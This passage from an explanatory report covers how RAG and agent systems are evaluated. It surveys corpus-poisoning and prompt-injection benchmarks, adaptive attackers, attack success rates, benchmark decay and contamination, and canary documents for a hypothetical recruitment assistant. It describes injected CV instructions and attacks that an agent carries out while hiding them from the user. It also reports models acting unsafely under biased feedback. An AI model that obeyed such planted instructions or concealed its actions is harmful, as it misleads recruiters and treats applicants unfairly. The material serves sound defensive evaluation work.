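The questions changed between rounds, so rows are most clearly compared within the same round. By the third round, biased feedback had added 19 points for GPT-5 and 25 for Gemini. Saved answers without feedback produced no steady rise. A recruiter who praises quick rankings and complains whenever the assistant stops to check a licence would be giving it similar feedback, probably unintentionally.

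Before any feedback, the planted notes raised Gemini's rate of unsafe answers to first-round questions from 27% to 67%. But in a separate set of tasks that required tools such as email, two Qwen models each acted unsafely in more than three-quarters of cases even after Xie and colleagues removed the notes.

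## Tests with hostile documents

Those experiments used Wikipedia articles, which nobody had written to mislead an AI system. When outsiders can write to a document store, some may try to mislead the system that reads it, in one of two ways. The first, which security researchers call corpus poisoning, is to write false content that the retriever ranks highly, such as a web page saying that an unaccredited college is accredited. The second, prompt injection, is to write instructions to the system, such as a line in a CV telling the recruitment assistant to put this applicant first.

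Poisoning with a false page works only if the page ranks among the top k search results and the model relies on it. An instruction injected into a CV reaches the model as soon as the assistant opens the application, but it works only if the model treats it as an order. Evaluators usually check the system's answers to see whether poisoning worked, and its actions to see whether an injection did.

### What the attacker may do, and what counts as success

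An attack success rate means little without knowing what the attacker could do and knew. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker who can add any text to the store by editing its sources, but cannot change users' questions or see inside the language model. Of the 13 attacks it collects from earlier research, ten are aimed at questions the attacker knows in advance, six require access to the retriever, and only one requires knowledge of what else is in the store. Knowing the question is realistic for the recruitment assistant, since any applicant for a warehouse post can guess that it will look for a forklift licence.

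Some of the attacks aim for a particular wrong answer and others for a refusal. Zhang and colleagues count how often the attacker gets the intended response and how often the system still answers correctly. In one test, a poisoning attack produced the attacker's chosen answer only 8% of the time, but just 68% of the answers were correct. The other 24% were wrong in ways the attacker hadn't chosen, and an evaluator who reported only the 8% would miss them. On the same store, two other attacks never succeeded and left at least 99% of answers correct, so the hostile text probably caused most of these errors.

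A test can also stop at the retriever. Yang, Zheng and colleagues, in *ShieldRAG*, count the share of questions for which at least one hostile document enters the top k, and also measure how many of the right passages the retriever still finds. With five passages per question from Natural Questions, they found:

| System | Questions that retrieve a hostile document | Right passages found |
|---|---|---|
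| Ordinary retriever, no attack | – | 29.7% |
| Ordinary retriever, attacked | 87.1% | 5.9% |
| TrustRAG, an earlier defence | 38.6% | 11.9% |
| ShieldRAG | 0% | 29.7% |

The second column matters because a retriever that returned nothing would also score 0% in the first column. ShieldRAG learns to recognise toxic text, so its 0% doesn't measure how it handles a politely worded page about a college's accreditation.

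Most test sets for agents pair an ordinary task with an attacker's goal. *AutoPI* (2026) explains that a program usually checks whether the attacker reached the goal by inspecting the agent's tool calls or the state of the simulated environment, for instance to see whether an email went to the wrong address. The evaluator should also check whether the agent finished the user's task, since an agent that refuses to open any mail avoids injection but fails any task that requires reading mail.

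### Poisoning works best where correct texts are scarce

Zhang and colleagues ran each attack on five standard question sets, then repeated it after adding first a moderate and then a large number of texts that contained the right answers. The table gives success rates on Natural Questions for four attacks that need no access to the retriever.

| Attack | Original store | More correct texts | Many more correct texts |
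|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG (false passages) | 62% | 11% | 3% |
| Prompt injection | 94% | 16% | 8% |
| CorruptRAG-AK (false passages) | 88% | 50% | 20% |
| JamInject (forces a refusal) | 85% | 3% | 2% |

The extra texts made every attack less successful, though on another question set CorruptRAG-AK still succeeded 44% of the time with the most extra texts. Retrieving more passages did not help on the original Natural Questions store. Of the seven defences in the study, those that try to detect hostile entries had almost no effect on most attacks, and the best, which combined several methods, only partly worked.

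These results come from known attacks, and current models may resist some of them better. The effect of the extra texts is more likely to last, because correct passages compete with false ones for places in the prompt whichever model reads it. This competition also means that a poisoning test can go out of date when the document store changes, even if the attacker does not. Suppose the policy library states a rule in six places and human resources deletes five of them. The library is now easier to keep consistent, but a false version of the rule competes with only one correct passage. On the web, a large university's accreditation appears on many sites and a small college's on perhaps two, so the assistant may be much easier to mislead about the small college.

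### Attackers who come back

Most poisoning tests insert the hostile documents once, into a fixed snapshot. In *RADAR*, Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026) call this the static setting and add a dynamic one, in which the attacker keeps adding documents and the number retrieved varies between time steps. The defender doesn't know how many there are or whether an attack is under way. In the voting designs described earlier, a margin that tolerates three corrupted pages may therefore protect an answer at first but fail later, when a fourth is retrieved.

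RADAR, their defence, selects a consistent group of documents much as ReliabilityRAG does, but also carries the previous answer forward as one more item in the comparison. The weight in favour of that old answer is

weight = πL / [πL + (1 − π)(1 − L)]

where π is how well the earlier documents supported the answer and L is how well today's documents support it, both from 0 to 1. Suppose the assistant concluded last week that a college was unaccredited, with π at 0.8. This week several new pages say the opposite, and L is only 0.3. The weight is 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.14), or about 0.63. With no earlier leaning either way (π = 0.5), it would have been 0.3.

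The calculation is the same if the college really gained accreditation this week and the new pages are honest. Like voting, memory delays true corrections, and an attack sustained for long enough looks like a genuine change. RADAR also forms its first memory from the first documents it retrieves, so if an attack succeeds on the first day, the memory protects the false answer as it would a true one.

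Chen, Lyu and colleagues report that RADAR was more robust than existing defences in both settings and needed little storage. Their attack schedule may be more widely useful to evaluators than the defence itself. An employer could copy it by planting no hostile pages in the first test snapshot, two in the second and five in the third, then checking how long a wrong answer persists after the pages are removed.

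### Test sets for agents and inboxes

AgentDojo is a widely used test set in which agents work in simulated offices, banks, travel services and Slack workspaces. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) extends it with attacks that a program generates and improves, and tests them on GPT-5 and two small open models across 80 pairs of tasks. An attack succeeds only if the agent calls a particular tool with the right details, which is a stricter standard than getting a chatbot to produce a forbidden sentence. LLMail-Inject, a public contest, is closer to the recruitment assistant's inbox. Participants sent messages to a simulated email assistant to try to make it take actions its user had not authorised, and could revise messages that failed.

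The security firm Gray Swan ran a larger contest with government institutes and several AI developers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) explains that an attack counted only if the agent both carried it out and hid it from the user. The 464 participants made over 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 (about 3.2%) succeeded, including some against every model. The concealment rule makes sense for recruitment, because a recruiter who receives a normal-looking ranking has no reason to check what else the assistant did.

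Gray Swan and its partners then built a fixed test from a new set of 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks that had worked on several models. Anthropic published results in the July 2026 system card (a developer's report on its tests of a new model) for Claude Opus 5. An attacker had a 0.2% chance of succeeding against Opus 5 with one attempt and a 2.0% chance with 15. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 3.1% and 20.0%. For Terra and Luna, two less capable versions of GPT-5.6, the 15-attempt figures were 30.4% and 43.9%. An employer that chooses a smaller model to save money on processing thousands of CVs shouldn't rely on the flagship's rate. Anthropic was comparing its own models with competitors', and it notes that the competitors' models may have run with additional safeguards.

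*INFUSE* (2026) tests 19 models on longer tasks, with 41,824 attack runs. A substantial fraction of the attacks worked, and agents rarely refused them openly. Safety filters designed for chat transferred poorly to instructions embedded in an agent's environment. Stricter instructions to the agent were the most effective single defence, but their effect on usefulness on ordinary tasks varied between models.

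### Why fixed attacks overstate safety

A fixed set of attacks becomes easier to defend against over time. Developers can train on similar examples and adjust their defences until the known attacks fail, while real attackers move on to new ones. Anthropic stopped reporting an earlier Gray Swan test because its models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases. A fixed set estimates the average loss over existing attacks, but attackers look for the worst case, W.

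*Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues) tested eight defences with attacks adapted to each one. The attacks got past all eight, with success rates consistently above 50%. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li) let an attacking model read the defender's responses and change its approach in later rounds. The success rate was between 0% and 1% when only the attacker's first attempt in each of the 21 scenarios was counted. A fixed test produces that kind of score because it doesn't let the attacker learn from failed attempts.

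Anthropic's card also allows a comparison for the same models without extra safeguards. Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan, made 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios.

| Model | Fixed attacks: success within 15 attempts | Shade: successful attempts | Shade: scenarios broken at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | 7.03% | 23 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | 0.56% | 13 of 40 |
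| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | 0.31% | 7 of 40 |

The scenarios differ, and Shade had far more attempts, so the table can't isolate the effect of adapting. But a buyer who saw only the 2.0% would hardly expect a persistent attacker to break a third of the coding scenarios. The models' ranking also changes, with Sonnet 5 worst on the fixed attacks and best against Shade.

Even the Shade figures may be too low for the newest models. Gray Swan's attacker practised on these 40 scenarios against earlier models before Anthropic applied it to the new ones, so it had adapted to the scenarios but not to any weakness peculiar to Opus 5. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes another developer's Shade test, warns that comparisons between models need caution because the attacker trained against Claude models. Another company's model could get a low Shade score partly because the attacker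 had not trained against that model.

Results from one environment are also a poor guide to results in another. According to VentureBeat, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attacks in a coding environment. When it operated a computer through the screen, single attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt, or 57.1% with safeguards. A recruitment assistant that reads mail through a direct connection could therefore be much safer, or much less safe, than the same model using a webmail page.

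*AutoPI* recommends testing with an attacker that tries as hard as it can, and publishing the number of attempts behind each rate. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) presents a method from a 14-model study that combines adaptive attacks with isolating one variable at a time. This method would help with the comparison above, where the attacker, the scenarios and the number of attempts all differ.

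### What falling rates mean for a busy inbox

Newer models resist prompt injection much better than older ones. Successful Shade attempts fell by more than 90% from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every injection test it includes. Pogorelec (2026) found in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* that cheaper models are improving too.

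Anthropic adds that its adaptive tests favour the attacker. Real attackers usually don't know the details of the system they are attacking, and repeated attempts may give them away.

This progress is real, but a new model isn't automatically more resistant. The fixed attacks' success rate within 15 attempts was 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, barely below the 20.8% for its predecessor, and *INFUSE* concludes that greater capability alone does not make a model robust. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* says that its attacks succeed on frontier models from every provider, though PromptArmor is a security company with a commercial interest in finding weaknesses. For the 129 browser scenarios, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 2.3% on the failure rate, which applies only to scenarios and attacks like those in the test.

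An inbox turns a low rate per attempt into a much larger one per year. If h hostile messages arrive and each succeeds independently with probability p, the expected number of successes is hp, and the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ʰ

Suppose the employer receives 10,000 applications a year, and either 1% or 5% contain an injection. The first two rates below are for Opus 5, on the fixed attacks and against Shade. In October, OpenAI reported a robustness score of 97.13% for GPT-6 Sol (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). The third rate comes from reading that score as the share of attacks that failed. The tests differ, so the rows can't be used to rank the models.

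| Success rate per message | 100 hostile messages: expected successes | Chance of at least one | 500 hostile messages: expected successes | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.2 | 18% | 1.0 | 63% |
| 0.56% | 0.6 | 43% | 2.8 | 94% |
| 2.87% | 2.9 | 95% | 14.4 | Nearly 100% |

The assumption that repeated attacks are independent is weak. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates against that model of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for 100. If the attempts had been independent, the rates for ten and 100 would have been 38% and 99%. The Shade results for Opus 5 show the same pattern. If all 40 scenarios had been equally weak, attackers with a 0.56% success rate per attempt would have broken about 27 of them within 200 attempts each, but they broke only 13.

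Successful attacks therefore cluster in certain scenarios, so the table probably overstates the chance of at least one success in a typical inbox. But an employer runs one assistant in one configuration and can't tell from an average whether it is among the weak ones. If it is, attacks will succeed more often than the average rate suggests.

The average rate also stops applying once applicants copy a successful wording from each other, as in the earlier example of a phrase that sends any CV to the top. Attacking through a shared document takes even less effort, because an attacker can plant it once and affect every agent that later reads it (*AgentCanary*, 2026). A pre-deployment evaluation can estimate p for the attacks it includes, but it can't measure h, which depends on what applicants do later.

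Filters that inspect incoming text help. With Anthropic's switched on, Shade's success rate against Opus 5 fell from 0.56% to 0.18%, and the number of broken scenarios fell from 13 to four. But a filter in a hiring system can also block honest applicants. If it wrongly blocked 0.5% of 9,900 honest applications, about 50 people would lose their chance of a job in order to stop about 100 attacks, nearly all of which would have failed anyway. The employer would do better to send flagged applications to a recruiter than to reject them.

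Most of these published rates also concern drastic actions, such as leaking data, deleting files or sending money. Designs that separate planning from reading can block many such actions. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) also tests defences outside the model against adaptive attacks. But an applicant who only wants a higher ranking doesn't need the assistant to use any tool. The employer could test for this by ranking the same 40 applications several times with an injection in one of them and several times without, then measuring how far that applicant moves beyond the ordinary variation between runs.

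## Repeating the evaluation as the documents and the web change

Continuous evaluation means rerunning a system's tests on the current documents, either at intervals or when monitoring detects a change. Each rerun measures the failure rate on the current snapshot, so the evaluator doesn't have to assume that this snapshot resembles the old one.

But test questions also go out of date. If the employer reruns last year's 200 questions on the recruitment assistant, the right answers to some will have changed, and others will concern colleges or web pages that no longer exist. The score may then change even if the assistant works as well as before.

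### How quickly test questions expire

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, checked 650 randomly chosen tasks from Mind2Web, a 2023 collection of tasks for agents that browse real websites. They found that 47% were invalid or had an outdated reference trajectory, the recorded series of steps that completes the task. A website redesign can make the recorded steps useless while the task remains possible, so the share of impossible tasks was probably below 47%.

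*WebForge* (Yuan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which 12% of a sample of Mind2Web tasks expired within a year. At that rate, about 23% would expire in two years, so the higher figure of 47% probably reflects a broader definition as well as the longer period.

An outdated answer key marks some correct answers as wrong, and it can also raise the score, because the assistant gains a mark whenever it repeats an old rule.

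Deleting every expired question leaves only questions about things that rarely change. In *Mind2Web 2*, Gou, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested ten AI search systems on 130 research tasks, 57 of which depended on changing information such as prices. Most of the systems did worse on those 57. An employer who keeps only questions with stable answers may therefore get a score that is too high, and won't learn whether the assistant detects updates.

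### Why scores from different dates don't compare

WebVoyager, a widely used test of web agents, has 643 tasks on 15 live websites. In *Emergence WebVoyager*, Akkil, Allaham and colleagues (2026) audited all the tasks and found more than 75 with fixed dates, such as a search for a hotel in Bali in January 2024. As tasks became impossible, developers changed or removed them in different ways.

| System | Tasks used | Who judged success | Reported success |
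|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-E | 643, with dates moved by eight months | People | 73.2% |
| Convergence | 640 | Software, then people | 82% |
| Skyvern 2.0 | 635 | Software | 85.8% |
| Browser Use | 588 | Software, with people reviewing apparent failures | 89% |
| OpenAI Operator | Unknown number removed | Not stated | 87% |

Browser Use excluded 55 tasks as impossible, but Akkil and colleagues thought many were merely difficult. Counting all 55 as failures would lower the agent's success rate from 89% to 81%. Skyvern made some tasks easier, for example by accepting a cookie recipe with 4.5 stars where the original required five. Even a new date can change a task's difficulty, because the agent may have to click through more months of a calendar to reach it.

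Akkil and colleagues produced a revised set of 535 tasks. Each task names the website the agent must use, and a script sets the dates relative to the day of the test. Evaluators may repeat a task after an outside problem such as a website outage, but not after the agent's own mistake. Two people judge each result against written criteria.

On this version, Operator completed 68.6% of tasks, compared with the 87% OpenAI had reported. The 18-point difference doesn't measure how much the web had changed, because Akkil and colleagues also replaced easy tasks and applied stricter rules.

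Many of the original WebVoyager tasks were too easy even before they expired. Xue and colleagues built a simple agent that sends a query to Google and looks for the answer on one of the resulting pages. It solved 51% of a sample of WebVoyager tasks, but only 22% of a sample from their own test, Online-Mind2Web. The newer test has 300 tasks on 136 websites. Of these tasks, 167 come unchanged from Mind2Web, and the rest are rewritten, borrowed from another test or new. Operator, the best of the six agents tested, completed 61% of the Online-Mind2Web tasks. Keeping WebVoyager up to date would therefore not have been enough to make its scores a good guide to wider use.

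### Frozen copies of the web

One remedy is to test every version of the system on the same fixed set of pages. The evaluator saves real pages or builds imitation ones, records the right answers, and blocks access to everything else. The answers can't go out of date, and changes on the web can't affect the comparison between versions.

A frozen copy contains only the pages that somebody chose to include. In *The Hard Part Comes After Search*, Gill, Ishmam and colleagues (2026) decided against using one for KNOWS, a test in which agents research a subject online and produce a document, spreadsheet or set of slides. They argue that limiting the sources would remove the challenge of finding the right ones. They also rejected the Internet Archive's saved pages, because the Archive limits how often search agents can use it and some of its copies of niche sites are broken.

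Yuan and colleagues describe a trade-off between realism, reproducibility and scale. Live websites are realistic but change, while controlled ones stay the same but usually lack pop-ups, cookie notices and network delays. Tests on either kind take a lot of manual work, which limits their size.

WebForge uses four AI agents to reduce that work. The first plans a task, the second builds a self-contained website for it, and the third adds disturbances such as pop-ups and delays. The fourth carries out the planned solution in a real browser to confirm that the task is possible. Of 1,260 generated tasks, 934 passed this check.

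Yuan and colleagues say this resolves the trade-off. Their case is strong for reproducibility and scale, but weaker for realism. Pop-ups and delays make a site behave more like today's web, but a self-contained site can't include a page an applicant will publish next month. An evaluator can vary a frozen site, as Ishmam and Marino did with their six designs, but has to think of the variations in advance.

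### Answers computed at the time of the test

A second remedy is to keep using the live web and update the questions and answers. The evaluator writes a question with gaps for the changing details, and a script fills them in just before the test. The evaluator then gets the right answer from a current source and saves that source in case the answer is later disputed. In one KNOWS task, for example, a program compares the stock prices in the agent's spreadsheet with current market data.

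Some tasks have too many acceptable answers for this to work. *Mind2Web 2* therefore gives each task a judging program that divides the requirements into smaller checks, 50 on average. These programs compare the system's claims with copies of the cited web pages, which the evaluators saved before judging. Human reviewers checked 720 of their judgements and found only seven errors.

But the program does not check whether the cited pages are true. If the recruitment assistant cites a false page about a college's accreditation, the program would count the claim as supported. A similar problem arises if the evaluator takes the answer key from the employer's own policy library. When human resources forgets to update a rule, the assistant's wrong answer will match the answer key and get full marks. The evaluator needs a separate source for the answers, such as the law or an official register.

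### New questions for each round

Updating the answers doesn't help if the model has already learned them in training. In the third remedy, the evaluator writes questions about recent events, confirms that the models can't answer them without searching, tests all the systems, and then retires the questions.

*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) uses new questions to test search agents. According to The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know*, nine models without search tools correctly answered 11% to 44.5% of the questions in BrowseComp, an older test, but fewer than 2% of the new ones. With search tools, the models scored about 25 to 40 points lower on the new questions than on BrowseComp, and their ranking changed. According to the article, scores fell because the models could no longer rely on memorised answers, not because the questions were harder.

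Keeping the difficulty constant from round to round is hard, and good questions take many hours to create. The 130 tasks in *Mind2Web 2* took at least 1,000 hours of work, and Gill and colleagues estimate 9 to 18 hours for each KNOWS task.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues describe a cheaper method in *Generating Leakage-Free Benchmarks for Robust RAG Evaluation*. Their software extracts the reasoning steps from an existing question and its documents, then replaces the people, places and things with others of the same type. It checks that the reasoning is unchanged and that a model can't answer the new question without the documents. An employer could turn a question about forklift licences in a warehouse into one about crane certificates in a dockyard. The employer would have to put the invented rule in a copy of the policy library, because adding it to the real one could mislead staff.

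### Keeping old and new versions comparable

Live tests need maintenance between rounds. *Mind2Web 2* promises a periodic review of its tasks, in which any task that website changes have made much harder or impossible will be replaced with one of similar complexity.

KNOWS has a more detailed policy. Gill and colleagues list 23 web addresses and 20 tasks that depend on data from particular websites, and commit to checking them regularly by hand. They will switch to automatic checks only after those checks have consistently agreed with the manual ones. Each change creates a new version of the test, and they keep the old versions so that readers can still interpret earlier results.

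Replacing tasks keeps a test the same size, but scores from the new version aren't directly comparable with scores from the old one. Akkil and colleagues prefer to delete an impossible task and recalculate every earlier score without it. All the scores then cover the same tasks, although the test gradually shrinks. Recalculation requires the result of every task from every earlier run, so an employer should save those results as well as the total score.

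The same task can become harder or easier when a website changes. *RMSWeb* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for training web agents, therefore tested all its own models within the same period. How long that period can be depends on the task, since a stock price may change within minutes but a college's accreditation may last for years. Running every system on one question before moving to the next also helps, because a page that changes partway through the test is then less likely to favour one system.

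A shared period makes systems comparable with each other, but not with last year's results. For that, the evaluator needs to run an unchanged reference system each time. Suppose version A of the recruitment assistant scored 80% last March. This March, its replacement, version B, scores 78% on the same questions with updated answers. The assistant seems to have become slightly worse, but when the evaluator also reruns version A, it scores only 70%. The change then has two parts:

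(B now − A then) = (A now − A then) + (B now − A now)

−2 = −10 + 8

Version A scores 10 points lower because the documents and answers changed, and version B scores 8 points higher than A under current conditions. With 200 questions, each difference has a margin of error of up to about 9 points if the results are independent, so B's 8-point advantage could be due to chance. Comparing the two versions question by question usually gives a narrower margin.

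This calculation works only if version A is unchanged, so a model that the evaluator can download and run is a safer reference than one that a supplier controls. The downloaded model's score may still fall over time because its training data doesn't cover recent events, even if the documents are no harder to use.

### Auditing public search assistants

The same problems affect anyone who wants to track public search assistants over time. Suppliers update these products continually, and outsiders usually can't rerun an old version.

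The results in *Mind2Web 2* provide a starting point for comparison. Gou and colleagues collected all the answers between April and June 2025, running each system three times on every task. OpenAI Deep Research fully completed 28% of tasks, Gemini Deep Research 18%, OpenAI Operator 10% and ChatGPT Search 6%. People completed 54% of a subset of 30 tasks.

This was a single round, so it gives no trend, and the products have since changed too much for the figures to describe them now. Gou and colleagues plan to date later results. Even with dates, a rise from 28% to 31% would be weak evidence of improvement, because the standard deviation between the three runs of OpenAI Deep Research was 4 percentage points.

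### When the answers leak onto the web

People copy the questions and answers of public tests to other websites, where an agent that searches the web may find them. When the test is repeated, the agent's score can then rise even if neither the agent nor the rest of the web has improved.

*Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) examined search agents on three common tests of knowledge and reasoning. For about 3% of the questions, the agents found the test data, with answers, on the file-sharing site Hugging Face. When the researchers blocked that site, accuracy on the affected questions fell by about 15%. If that means 15 percentage points, overall accuracy fell by only about half a point. Further experiments suggested that Hugging Face might not be the only source of leaks.

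A simple search for the answers can exaggerate the problem. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports that web searches for 513 questions from MMLU, a popular multiple-choice test, returned the correct answer for 25.3% of them. But a page can contain the right answer because it is a good source on the subject. When much of the question's wording also had to appear, the figure fell to 13.8%.

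In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguished between an agent finding a site that may host the test, finding the question's text, and finding the question with its answer. They measured how much of the question's wording appeared in each page, then used a language model to check whether the page also gave the answer. Across six sets of medical questions, the agent Tongyi Deep Research found explicit answers most often for MedMCQA, at about 24% of questions, but for only 1% of questions in the more recent MedXpertQA.

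When the agent found an explicit answer to a MedMCQA question, the share of correct predictions rose from 19% at that step to 79% at the next. Some of this rise might have happened without the answer, because Wang and colleagues counted steps without a prediction as wrong. Merely finding a site that might host the test did not consistently help.

They report that leaks raised scores by up to 4 points on 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult general test. This estimate seems too high, because the agent found explicit answers to only three of the questions, which could have added at most 2 points. The 4 points match the gap between the agent's overall score and its score on questions for which no suspicious site appeared, but those questions may have been harder.

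Frequent leaks don't always raise scores much. Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 questions from another set, MedQA. It scored 99% with web search and 97% without, so it had little room to improve. Valyu Deep Research, which seems to rely on selected medical sources, opened no such pages for the same questions. But its leakage rate was 78% on a test whose questions came from articles in one of those sources.

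Wang and colleagues recommend closed test environments, controlled access to test data, and complete records of each agent's searches. *Mind2Web 2* takes a similar precaution by publishing the judging programs for only ten of its tasks. The employer's test could leak without reaching the web. If somebody saves the answer key in a shared folder that the recruitment assistant indexes, the assistant may find it in every later round. A version that keeps notes could also retain its answers from the previous test. The evaluator should therefore keep the key outside every document store, clear any notes the assistant made during testing, and search each run's records for text from the questions.

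### Testing on a private inbox

Inboxes are harder to test repeatedly because outside evaluators often can't copy them. Job applications contain addresses, health information and employment histories, which the applicants didn't send for a software test. The employer may also delete the applications once it has filled the post, so last year's snapshot may no longer exist.

One option is synthetic mail. The evaluator writes applications from invented people, decides in advance how the assistant should rank them, and loads them into a test account. They can share this mail, reuse it every year and include hostile messages without putting anyone's data at risk. LLMail-Inject, the contest described earlier, used a simulated email assistant in this way.

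Synthetic mail has the same weakness as a frozen website. Synthetic applications may all be tidy and complete, while real ones include badly scanned certificates, long forwarded conversations and CVs in unexpected formats. The synthetic ones also won't change when applicants start using a new template or copy a new trick from each other.

Alternatively, the employer can test on site by running the assistant on real applications inside its own systems, with outgoing mail switched off. Recruiters judge a random sample without seeing the assistant's ranking, and the employer releases only the totals. The test uses current mail, but outsiders can't check the judgements, and recruiters may disagree about who should rank first. The sample is also likely to be small. By the rule of three, even 300 applications without a failure would leave an upper limit of 1% on the failure rate.

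The two methods work better together. Suppose the assistant misjudges 2% of synthetic applications and 9% of real ones. The synthetic set is too easy, and the employer can look for what the misjudged real applications have in common. If many include scanned certificates, the evaluator can add invented scans to the synthetic set. Real applications with the names changed could still identify people with unusual careers, although they would be quicker to prepare.

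Synthetic applicants also let the evaluator separate the effects of changes in the inbox from those of changes elsewhere. If the evaluator submits the same 40 invented applications each quarter, with the current policy library and live web, only the inbox stays fixed. If the ranking then changes by more than it ordinarily varies between runs, the cause must be the library, the web, or the assistant itself. Rerunning the applications with a saved copy of the old library would show whether the library was responsible.

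## Canary documents in running systems

A test inbox or a saved copy of the library leaves out parts of the live system, such as its current index, permissions and mail filters. To check those parts, an evaluator can add a harmless document, called a canary document, to the running system and ask a question that should lead the system to it. The evaluator knows the correct response in advance and can check whether the system gives it.

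Four kinds of canary document suit the recruitment assistant. A document with an invented fact tests whether the assistant finds new material and stops using it after deletion. A document that only some staff may see tests whether the system enforces permissions. A document with a harmless instruction tests whether the assistant obeys text it should only read. The fourth kind contains a marker string, which is a unique code in the employer's test material. If a model can later reproduce the code, the material may have entered its training data.

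### From security decoys to marker strings

Security teams have long used decoys. A honeypot is a computer system with no real purpose, so any interaction with it is suspect, as *Optional Traps* (2026) explains. Honeytokens apply the same idea to data. According to *PHANTOM* (2026), Spitzner described four kinds: fake user accounts, files, database records and login details. Juels and Rivest later proposed "honeywords", decoy passwords that trigger an alert when a thief tries one.

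In programming, a canary is a value that a program places next to sensitive memory. If an attack overwrites the value, the program stops. *Detecting RAG Extraction Attack via Dual-Path Runtime Integrity Game* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to RAG and stresses that a canary signals a breach but doesn't prevent one.

Machine learning researchers put canaries in training data. *The Secret Sharer* (2018) used canaries of five or seven random words to test whether Google's email-writing model memorised private text. In 2022, the BIG-bench team published a unique string with the tasks in its large test of language models, so that developers could find pages containing the tasks and leave them out of training data.

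Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) planted synthetic documents in a RAG collection so that its owner could tell whether someone else's system was using it (*Dataset Protection via Watermarked Canaries in Retrieval-Augmented LLMs*). Much of the later research also concerns copying, so an employer that uses canary documents to check its own assistant is using a method that researchers have mostly tested for another purpose.

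### A set for the recruitment assistant

| Canary | Where it goes | Question or task | Correct response | Protection for real applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New fact | A library page on the fictional "Tarnwick hoist card" | How long is the card valid? | 31 months | No real post requires the card |
| Deleted fact | The same page, which staff then delete | The same question | The library has no rule on this | As above |
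| Restricted fact | A pay note for a fictional post, in a folder for senior managers | A recruiter without access asks about the pay | No figure, and no retrieval of the note | The note contains no real person's data |
| Harmless instruction | A fictional CV with a hidden request to use the phrase "copper lantern" | Rank the applicants for a test vacancy | Normal reasons, without the phrase | Every applicant for the vacancy is fictional |
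| Marker string | Every file of test material | Ask each new model to complete the string | The model can't | The files contain no real applications |

The employer should switch off outgoing email for the test vacancy and leave the vacancy out of hiring statistics. It also needs a register that lists an owner and a removal date for each canary.

Canary documents work best when their subjects are fictional. An invented rule about real crane certificates could mislead staff or keep a crane driver from getting an interview. A rule about a made-up certificate, such as a "Tarnwick hoist card", is safer because nobody holds one.

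A broken system can also produce some of the correct responses. If a mail filter deletes the fictional CV, the phrase "copper lantern" won't appear, but the model hasn't resisted anything. The evaluator should therefore check the logs to confirm that the CV reached the model, and check that the assistant's reason mentions an ordinary detail from the CV, such as nine years in warehouses.

### Finding new documents and forgetting deleted ones

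*SentinelRAG* (Kwok, Yang and colleagues, 2026) planted 50 documents about fictional things in each of four collections and asked one question about each document. With GPT-5-mini, 39 to 49 of the 50 answers matched the planted fact, depending on the collection. In collections without the planted documents, at most 1% of answers matched.

A match is strong evidence that the system read the document. A miss is weaker evidence of a fault, since 11 of the 50 questions failed on one collection even though nothing was broken. An evaluator needs to record each canary's initial success rate, then look for a drop in that rate.

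Companies have used similar tests on the live web. *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* (Corral, Singhal and colleagues) describes one by the network company Cloudflare. Cloudflare bought new domains that no search engine had indexed, told crawlers not to visit them, and asked Perplexity and ChatGPT about them. Perplexity described the pages in detail, while ChatGPT's crawler read the instruction and stopped.

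Reddit (2025) describes a similar trap in a court complaint, comparing it to marked banknotes in a bank robbery. According to The Decoder, only Google's crawler could reach the test post, yet its content appeared in Perplexity's results within hours. This is an allegation, and Perplexity called its approach "principled and responsible" in Bloomberg's *Reddit Sues Perplexity, Others Over Alleged Data Scraping*. An employer could similarly measure how long a new page takes to appear in its assistant's answers by publishing one about a fictional college and asking about it every hour.

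In *Ghost Echoes*, Mukkuzhi, Uwayisenga and colleagues (2026) tested deletion by planting synthetic personal records in five vector databases. They confirmed that each record ranked first for its query, deleted it, waited two to five seconds on the slower systems, and searched again. The record was missing from the top 40 results in all 270 trials. The check before deletion is essential because a record that the search never found would also pass the deletion test.

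Mukkuzhi and colleagues also claim that deleted records go on influencing later searches, but their evidence for this is weaker. They compared deleting the top result with deleting a document outside the top five, and only the first deletion necessarily changes the search results. A deletion test can also pass while the deleted data remains in storage. *Ghost Vectors* (2026) reports that deleted vectors remained on disk in three systems, although queries could no longer reach them.

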